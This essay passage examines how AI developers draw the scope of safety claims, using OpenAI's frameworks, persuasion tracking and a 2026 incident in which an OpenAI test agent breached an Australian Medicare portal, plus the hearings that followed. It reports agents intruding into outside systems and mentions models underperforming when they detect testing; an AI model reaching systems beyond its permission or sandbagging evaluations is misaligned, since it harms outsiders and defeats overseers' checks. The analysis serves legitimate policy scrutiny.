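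OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Because OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave during training, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model then. The legal framework sets another boundary. It covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, but only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Someone who reads that OpenAI "has a safety case" should therefore ask which stage it covers.

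The stages a safety case covers also affect whose harm counts. An agent that escapes during training can damage the computers of people who have never used the model and had no chance to decline the risk. A safety claim that starts at release doesn't cover that harm.

### Value, fact or both

Most of these choices are mixed, and the table separates the parts.

| Choice | What evidence could show | What people still have to choose | Type |
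|---|---|---|---|
| Harms tracked | What the model can help someone do | Whether slow or repairable harms deserve the same care | Both |
| Whose harm counts | Where the effects fall | How to weigh one group's losses against another's | Mostly value |
| Acceptable risk | How likely a disaster is | How likely is too likely, and for what benefit | Value, given the odds |
| Comparison | What rivals' models can do | Whether a rival's carelessness lowers one's own duty | Both |
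| Users and settings | Who uses the model, and how | Which of them the developer must protect | Both |
| Stages covered | Whether danger arises before release | Who may be exposed to an experiment | Mostly fact |

Some people would dispute these labels. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological weapons, for example, looks technical, but it involves questions of both fact and value. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on his blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold from significantly helping attackers to functionally replacing scarce, world-leading experts. He calls this a weakening, because it presumes that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. Whether that is true is a question of fact, on which a virologist's opinion would be worth more than most people's. How sure Anthropic should be before it relies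 on the answer is a question of value, as it was with the cut-off in the clinic study. Mowshowitz also makes an objection that requires no knowledge of virology, which is that the system card calls the change a "clarification" while the policy itself correctly calls it a revision.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz go further in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by distinguishing norms that a system doesn't yet know but could learn from norms on which people haven't agreed. Researchers who hope to build safe AI by having it learn human values treat the problem as one of missing knowledge, which would make many of the value questions in the table more like questions of fact. Dobbe and colleagues think that for contested uses there is often no standard to learn yet, because people still have to work it out together. They seem right about the level of acceptable risk, since no amount of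 data on what people now tolerate could establish whether a developer may impose that risk on them.

"Measurable" is the most misleading of OpenAI's five criteria because it sounds purely factual. The criterion has a practical purpose, since a developer can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it also means a harm may go untracked because nobody has paid for a test, much as the county's consultant drew circles because nobody had measured the wind.

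A recent proposal from OpenAI raises the same difficulty. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far. But OpenAI also proposes how to measure the distance, using other tests and a score called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the score does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Society would therefore be choosing a limit on a scale that leaves out some of what it wants to limit, as the health authority was when its analyst offered it a choice of minutes.

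### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had a category for persuasion. A model reached its highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said so in both the new framework and the post announcing it.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and because persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria, which concern severe harms. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

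In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejected the argument. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking them. OpenAI's framework supports him. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, so it evidently thinks that a risk can need a response from society and still belong on the list of risks it tracks.

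The other reason is stronger but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Perhaps no test tracks it closely enough, or perhaps its effects are too gradual. If OpenAI thinks persuasion could never lead to thousands of deaths, that is a factual claim, and it could publish the evidence. If it accepts that a model might swing an election but doesn't count this as severe because nobody dies, that is a value judgment that voters might want to discuss. An outsider can't tell which of these positions to challenge.

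Three months later, the EU's code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, and OpenAI signed it. The code covers much the same technology but draws the boundary elsewhere. This doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, but it gives Ulrich's critic the alternative they need, one that somebody seriously defends. OpenAI also deserves some credit for announcing the change and publishing its reasons, which people could then dispute. A developer that had never listed persuasion would not have had to explain leaving it out.

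### Giving affected people a place in the argument

A safety case normally contains only the views of the people who write and review it. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader form in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023). The top claim in their template is that using a system in its intended context is ethically acceptable. To support it, the developer has to argue that the system does good, avoids unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy, and that its benefits and risks fall fairly on those it affects. They tried the template on an imaginary robot taxi service in a city centre. Cyclists and pedestrians would share the danger with the passengers but not get the rides, so a good average result for the whole city wouldn't be enough to show that the service was fair.

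In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and other colleagues built this template into a larger one that also covers general-purpose models. They want developers to balance safety against other ethical concerns and to make an argument that covers the whole system, including the people around it.

These templates record the villagers' 45 minutes even when the total looks good, but they don't specify who should fill them in. A developer could complete every part of the fairness argument without speaking to any cyclists, and its conclusion about what cyclists would accept would then be a guess.

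The hazard analysis by Rismani and colleagues has the same gap. They concluded that the usual STPA setup was "too narrow" for AI, because analysts concentrate on deaths, injuries and damage and draw the boundary around technical parts. They added losses such as a diabetic patient's comfort and autonomy, and widened the boundary to include the processes by which people develop and use a system. For the text-to-image case, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen, including artists who used such models. But for the insulin system they met two researchers every month for eight months, and for a system that warns doctors of infection in premature babies they relied on a meeting with its developers and a published paper. They don't mention asking any patients or parents, though they recommend community-based and participatory methods for finding losses.

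Their boundary also differs from Ulrich's because it marks what somebody can control. In their example, a builder repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. If a tile falls on the neighbour, she has still suffered a loss, and the builder's lack of control over her garden doesn't justify removing her from the list. Likewise, a developer may have no control over how a hospital uses its model and still have to count the patients.

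Dobbe and colleagues give affected people the most active role. They want developers to set up channels for these people to object to the definition of safety itself, and they think developers shouldn't choose that definition on other people's behalf. They treat dissent as feedback that the developer's specification is missing something. Such dissent is very close to a boundary challenge, except that the developer invites it.

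A developer couldn't invite everyone whom a general-purpose model might affect, for the same reasons that made Goodin's principle unworkable. But it could publish the context of its safety case before testing, including the harms, the comparison and the stages it intends to cover, and answer objections. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September when it asked for feedback on its training guidelines, though it didn't promise to answer.

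## Which challenges to an AI safety claim need technical knowledge

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent reached non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had been testing the agent inside the company, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of it only in September. The security team emailed the agency on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

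The staff of Services Australia weren't taking part in OpenAI's test and didn't know about it. A safety claim about released models leaves out outsiders like them. It is less clear how much they, or anyone else without technical training, could have challenged such a claim beforehand.

Suppose a librarian reads OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model. She could ask at least six questions about it. The table orders them by how much technical knowledge she would need to judge the answers.

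| Question | What she needs to know to judge the answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided that this level of risk is acceptable? | Who made the decision, and for whom |
| Why does OpenAI track these harms and not others? | OpenAI's reasons for its list |
| Who speaks for outsiders whose systems the model may reach during testing? | Whether anyone has that job, and roughly how a test can reach an outside system |
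| Why compare the model with a world that has rivals' models? | What the comparison is for, and whether the rivals' models are as dangerous |
| Is the excluded route to harm really negligible? | An expert's estimate of how often it happens, and what "negligible" means |
| Did the tests bring out the model's full ability? | How to test models |

### Who accepted the risk, and which harms count

OpenAI can easily say who decided, because its framework leaves the decision to the company's leaders. Its best defence is that somebody had to choose a level of risk and no legislature had set one. The librarian can judge this defence without knowing anything about models. It explains why OpenAI made the choice, but not why people with no connection to the company should have to accept that level of risk.

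OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has come close to conceding this. In October 2026 he told an Australian parliamentary committee that the "representatives of society need to make more decisions", according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. He was talking about when companies should report a breach, but his reasoning applies at least as well to how much risk they may impose.

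Engineers can't settle the question for her either. Rismani and colleagues point out that safety engineers have usually applied their methods where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. They find no such agreement about AI, and an opinion poll wouldn't supply it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports a JWS Research survey from August 2026 in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity and 28 per cent were conflicted. The survey shows that many people are worried, but not what yearly chance of a disaster Australians would accept.

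When the librarian asks why OpenAI tracks these harms and not others, OpenAI's best reply is that a short list lets its staff test the worst dangers thoroughly, and that other rules cover the rest. She can check whether the reason for leaving out one harm would also remove a harm that stayed on the list, as Mowshowitz did with persuasion. She can also ask which other rule covers the harm she has in mind, and whether a bad result under that rule could delay a release. If it couldn't, OpenAI may still have a good reason for leaving that harm off its list, but pointing to the other rule doesn't fully explain the choice.

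Etienne Brisson challenged a boundary judgment about AI when he testified before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to openparliament.ca, he accepted that people should think about AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and added that "we also have to think about what happens with users". He needed no technical knowledge to say that harm to users should be considered. Showing that a chatbot had caused a particular person's illness would be much harder, and would probably take both a doctor and someone who understood the chatbot. OpenAI could therefore agree with Brisson that harm to users should be counted and still dispute how many cases there are.

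### Outsiders and rivals

A developer's best reply to the criticism that it doesn't consult outsiders in advance is that it can't, because it doesn't know who they will be. An agent looking for figures on medical spending could end up on any of thousands of websites. The developer therefore isolates and monitors the agent, and contacts anyone whose system the agent reaches.

This is a fair reply to the point about consultation, but it is also a good reason to have a witness, in Ulrich's sense, for whoever turns out to be affected. A government safety institute could do that job, for instance by asking before a test what would happen if the agent reached a hospital. The librarian can find out whether anyone has the job and who they report to, but she can't judge whether the isolation works.

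Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, at the same hearing, Kwon also suggested Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might use agents to attack them on purpose. The advice is sensible, since an agent that gets into a portal by accident has found a weakness that a criminal could use. But it leaves website owners to pay for protection against OpenAI's tests as well as against criminals. Owners may well need better security, but they can still question how OpenAI runs its tests.

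The question about rivals' models takes a little more technical knowledge. OpenAI's best reply to it is that those models exist, so a forecast that ignored them would exaggerate how much OpenAI's own caution protects people. This is right if the aim is to predict how many more attacks there will be. The reply is weaker if the aim is to decide whether OpenAI has behaved responsibly, since two equally careless companies could each use it to excuse themselves. The librarian can follow this distinction as well as an engineer can, but she would need an engineer's help to check whether a rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as OpenAI believes.

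Comparisons between companies are easy to misread without technical help. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of the country's government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But Anthropic had also discovered that its models got into the systems of three other organisations, as The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports, so the Australian finding alone doesn't show that its tests were safer than OpenAI's. To compare the two companies fairly, someone would have to know how many similar tests each had run and how closely each had looked for breaches.

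### A route that the developer leaves out

Developers leave some routes to harm out of a safety case because they think the chance of harm is negligible. Whether they are right depends partly on facts the librarian can't check and partly on what they mean by "negligible".

Suppose engineers estimate that an agent being tested gets into an outside system once in ten million runs. They might well call that negligible, and someone without technical knowledge can't correct their estimate. But she can ask how many runs there are. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At the engineers' rate, every billion runs would produce 100 intrusions.

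The rate in this example is invented, and nobody can work out the real one from what OpenAI has published. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents took actions that people hadn't intended, but one organisation may have had several incidents, and some incidents may have gone unnoticed. Still, the example shows why "per run", though convenient for a developer, is a poor unit for outsiders, who care how many intrusions there will be in a year and how bad the worst could be. Someone who asks "negligible per what?" is challenging a boundary judgment, and needs only multiplication to see why the answer matters.

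The developer's best reply is to publish the estimated rate, the number of runs and the worst result it thinks plausible. It can add that it has since made intrusions less likely. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. Whether the alarm works is a question of fact, and the librarian has to rely on someone who can examine it. But she can judge for herself whether 100 minor intrusions, or even one into a hospital's records, would be tolerable, because that is a question of value.

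She can also ask how low the rate would have to be. If the public would tolerate ten intrusions per billion runs, the rate has to fall to one in 100 million, a tenth of the engineers' estimate. An expert can then say whether that is realistic. This is better than asking an expert whether the risk is "negligible", which would let the expert choose the limit.

### The model's full ability

A test can only show what a model did, and the model may be able to do more. The testers may have given it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. It might also have done worse than it could because it detected that it was being tested.

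In another invented case, a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 30 of 100 difficult tasks. Its model completes 12, then 26 after the testers give it better tools and more time. The librarian asks whether another team could have got it to 31. OpenAI has a strong reply to such questions, since it tries to test its models as a determined attacker would. But only someone who knows how to test models can judge whether the testers did that well.

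In the earlier examples, a critic showed everyone that there was another option by naming something else to count, such as households or the walk up the hill. The librarian has no such alternative to offer, because she and the testers already agree about what to count. If the testers say that 26 is close to the model's limit, she can't tell whether to believe them. Her question would still be a boundary challenge on Ulrich's widest definition, because the testers decided which tools to try and when to stop, but that definition isn't useful here.

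She can still ask who else has tried, how far the score is from the threshold, and what the developer will do if it turns out to be wrong. The first question is about who counts as an expert, and it has become a practical one in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee proposed in its final report that independent evaluators be placed inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. These evaluators could answer the question about full ability far better than any member of the public.

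Independent testers of AI systems would need to be skilled. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans for independent testing by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has a professional interest in the answer, but the question is fair, and someone without technical knowledge could have asked it.

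### The hearing of 6 October

The joint select committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October 2026. Kwon began with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The committee's 12 members were Labor, Liberal and independent politicians.

The committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to government ministers. Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". He added that this wasn't good enough. By calling the breach technical, OpenAI's staff made a boundary judgment about who needed to hear about it, and they sent the news to a public address for security tips. The legislators could see that this was a choice without knowing how the agent got in.

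The legislators also suggested that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, and Kwon agreed. Judging how well an agency can detect intruders takes technical knowledge, but the legislators could understand from his answer that the public had depended on the company to disclose the breach.

Other answers were about what the company knew and when. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September without mentioning the breach. Kwon said Altman hadn't known of it then, although other people at OpenAI had. He said the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites and would support a law requiring companies to report them. He also said OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard for when to notify people, and should have talked to more people about it.

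Almost all of this concerns scope rather than technique: whom OpenAI owed an answer, how soon, and who should make the rule. But in press accounts of the hearing, most of the questions are about what OpenAI did after the breach. It would have been more searching to ask why the company let an agent without the usual safeguards work on live websites at all, and how many intrusions a year it had been prepared to accept. Members may have asked this in exchanges that reporters left out.

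Kwon's willingness to answer doesn't show that a resident at a public meeting would get an answer. OpenAI wanted something from Australia, where it had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from a large data centre that was still awaiting clearance. The woman in Eastwick had a good question about the wind, but the county had no comparable reason to satisfy her.

### A question from the minister's office

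Like OpenAI, Services Australia treated the breach as technical, and it rated the impact as "low". An 18 September briefing for the minister responsible described the breach the same way. It noted no evidence that patients' records had been accessed and stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. That was a reasonable conclusion if the measure of a breach is how many people's private data it exposes.

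The next day, a staff member in the minister's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether the agency had involved the government's AI Safety Institute. McDonald said it hadn't, because his team had been dealing with the breach "from a cyber incident perspective". The staff member suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

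As far as the messages show, nobody had Ulrich's questions in mind, and the person who asked was an insider. Even so, a question that required no knowledge of computers showed that the agency had looked at the breach from only one side. It had asked whether an intruder had taken private data, while the institute might ask why an AI system had become an intruder. The staff member's reason, that other people would ask the same thing, supports Ulrich's confidence in public discussion.

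### Four general replies

A developer can give one general reply to all six questions instead of answering each separately. It can say that it has disclosed its scope, that the law sets the scope, that it can assess only what it can measure, or that it can't say more for security reasons.

A developer can reply that it has disclosed the scope, and this works if it also narrows its conclusion to match, as the engineer did with his flood wall. But how useful a disclosure is depends on the form used to make it. The Canadian government published a register of its own AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed what all 409 entries, from 42 of more than 200 organisations, contained and left out. Most entries described the technology and the time it was supposed to save, but few explained how staff learned to use a system, how uncertain its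 results were, or how much freedom officials had to overrule it. Almost a quarter didn't specify what data the system used.

One of the systems flags high-risk travellers and goods for border officers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but the entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must stop her. The register also doesn't list Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa applications, at least under that name. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability".

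The study looked only at the register, so a department may train its staff very well without recording it there. The register also covers the government's own use of AI, not developers' safety claims. But a safety case could easily have similar omissions. If the template has a space for test scores and none for the outsiders a test might reach, a developer can fill it in completely and honestly and still leave the librarian with nothing to say about her third question. Under Ulrich's argument, disclosure is adequate only where it covers the choices people would want to dispute.

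"The law sets it" is the best possible answer to the question of who decided, if it is true, because legislators have an authority to choose for the public that OpenAI's leaders lack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying the authorities was up to them, so the law hadn't set it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had opened no investigation, but that was because nobody had formally reported a crime. When journalists asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

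Some people had thought about this risk even though the law didn't cover it. In August 2025, ten months before the breach, an advocacy group published a report in which experts judged the government's protections against various threats from AI. According to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), 80 per cent of them found the measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate. The group was campaigning for stricter rules, so it isn't a neutral source, but it had warned about the kind of danger that later occurred.

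Complying with a law also doesn't show that a product is safe, only that the developer may sell it. Nor does it show that the affected people accepted the risk, unless they had some part in making the law. A company that complies with a California law can't tell the staff of an Australian agency that their representatives accepted the risk.

A developer can't put a number on everything, but the reply about measurement doesn't justify leaving a harm out, because a developer can list a risk and say that it doesn't know how large it is. What a company can measure also depends on what it will pay for, and a harm can occur before anyone looks for it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American technology company, OpenAI began searching its records for similar incidents and found the Medicare breach. By the time of the hearing, it said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have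 its models search about 50 petabytes of data.

Some losses would still be hard to measure however much OpenAI spent. Australians trust Medicare, and they may trust it less after reading that an American company's software got into it. The hazard analysis used by Rismani and colleagues would at least let an analyst record this, because it counts any disregard or violation of a stakeholder's values as a loss. The analyst could write "loss of public trust, size unknown", which is more informative than leaving a blank.

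Security is a better reason for silence than the other three, at least for some of the questions, because nobody should publish instructions for getting into a government portal. The Australian government had commissioned a rapid review of the breach from its own agencies, and in November it published the review's 18 recommendations but not the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested this was for reasons of national security. Marles nevertheless told the public that the report had concluded the country has "really good cybersecurity protections". Australians therefore had a favourable verdict and no way to see what it covered. The government could have kept every weakness secret and still said which agencies the review had examined and what it had counted as good protection.

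Attackers would sometimes benefit from knowing exactly which route to harm the developer has left out, or how testers got the most out of a model. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify for these questions, which a layperson couldn't have judged anyway and which evaluators with access to the company could examine for her. The case for secrecy about scope is much weaker, because attackers would hardly ever benefit from knowing who accepted a risk, why a harm isn't on the list or who speaks for outsiders.

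Officials may also have several motives for keeping something quiet. While his team was still securing the portal, McDonald told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without the agency's agreement. The minister's staff had also asked whether OpenAI planned to announce the breach itself. McDonald may simply have been prudent, but outsiders could not have known whether officials wanted to protect the portal or avoid bad headlines.

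### Being consulted and changing the scope

An authority that consults people changes the scope of its rules only if the rules then cover a harm, a group of people or a stage of development that they didn't cover before. Australia has recently consulted people a good deal and has begun to make some of these changes.

An Australian Senate committee held an inquiry into AI in 2024. In its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), the committee asked for a new law on high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly list general-purpose models. The government replied in April 2026, about 17 months later. It thanked everyone who had sent a submission or appeared at a hearing, but it kept existing laws as the foundation of its approach and did not put general-purpose models on any such list (Australian Government, 2026).

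The Medicare breach came to light five months after that. On 12 October, six days after questioning Kwon, the new committee wrote to Albanese with its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them.

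On 10 November the government announced a new regulator and mandatory safety requirements. Less than eight weeks earlier, the minister's briefing had found no regulatory implications. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing the Guardian, reports that one proposed duty is to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and use. That would cover testing, the stage at which the agent reached the portal. The government also accepted a recommendation to "consider" making companies report safety problems within a set time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which includes "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. A company might then have to report its agent's misbehaviour even if nobody lost any data.

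These would be real changes of scope, and elected non-experts probably had some influence on them, since the government said its plan was in line with the committee's early advice. But the government had commissioned its own review in September, before the hearing, carried out by agencies including the country's electronic intelligence service, so outsiders can't tell how much the committee added. The changes are also still proposals. The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, doesn't alter any law, and the government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027.

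OpenAI changed its practice sooner. Kwon said that it would now notify the people affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. OpenAI's procedures now include outsiders in a way they didn't in June. The company had made these changes before the hearing, so the questions there can't have caused them. Public anger and the Australian government's reaction may have helped.

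Copyright is a clearer example of affected people speaking for themselves, although most safety claims don't cover it. The government was reportedly considering letting AI companies train on published work unless its owners opted out. Kate Gilchrist of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation told the committee that this "places the burden on rights holders", because the broadcaster couldn't search the whole internet for places to opt out. She was challenging the plan's assumption that owners can find out where their work is, and she didn't need to know how companies train models to do so. The committee's final report recommends that creators keep control of their work and get paid for it. It doesn't expressly require companies to ask permission, which Senator Pocock argued for in a dissenting report.

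Gilchrist spoke for a national broadcaster with its own legal staff, and the recording industry also sent its chief executive. Individual artists have the same right to object but seldom get to speak at hearings. The committee was similarly concerned that smaller rights holders have little power over how companies use their work. It recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could hear from such people regularly, not just after an incident.

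The law planned for 2027 will have to specify whether a company must report an intrusion it considers harmless. If it doesn't have to, the company will still decide what counts as harm. Services Australia itself first assessed the impact of the Medicare breach as low.
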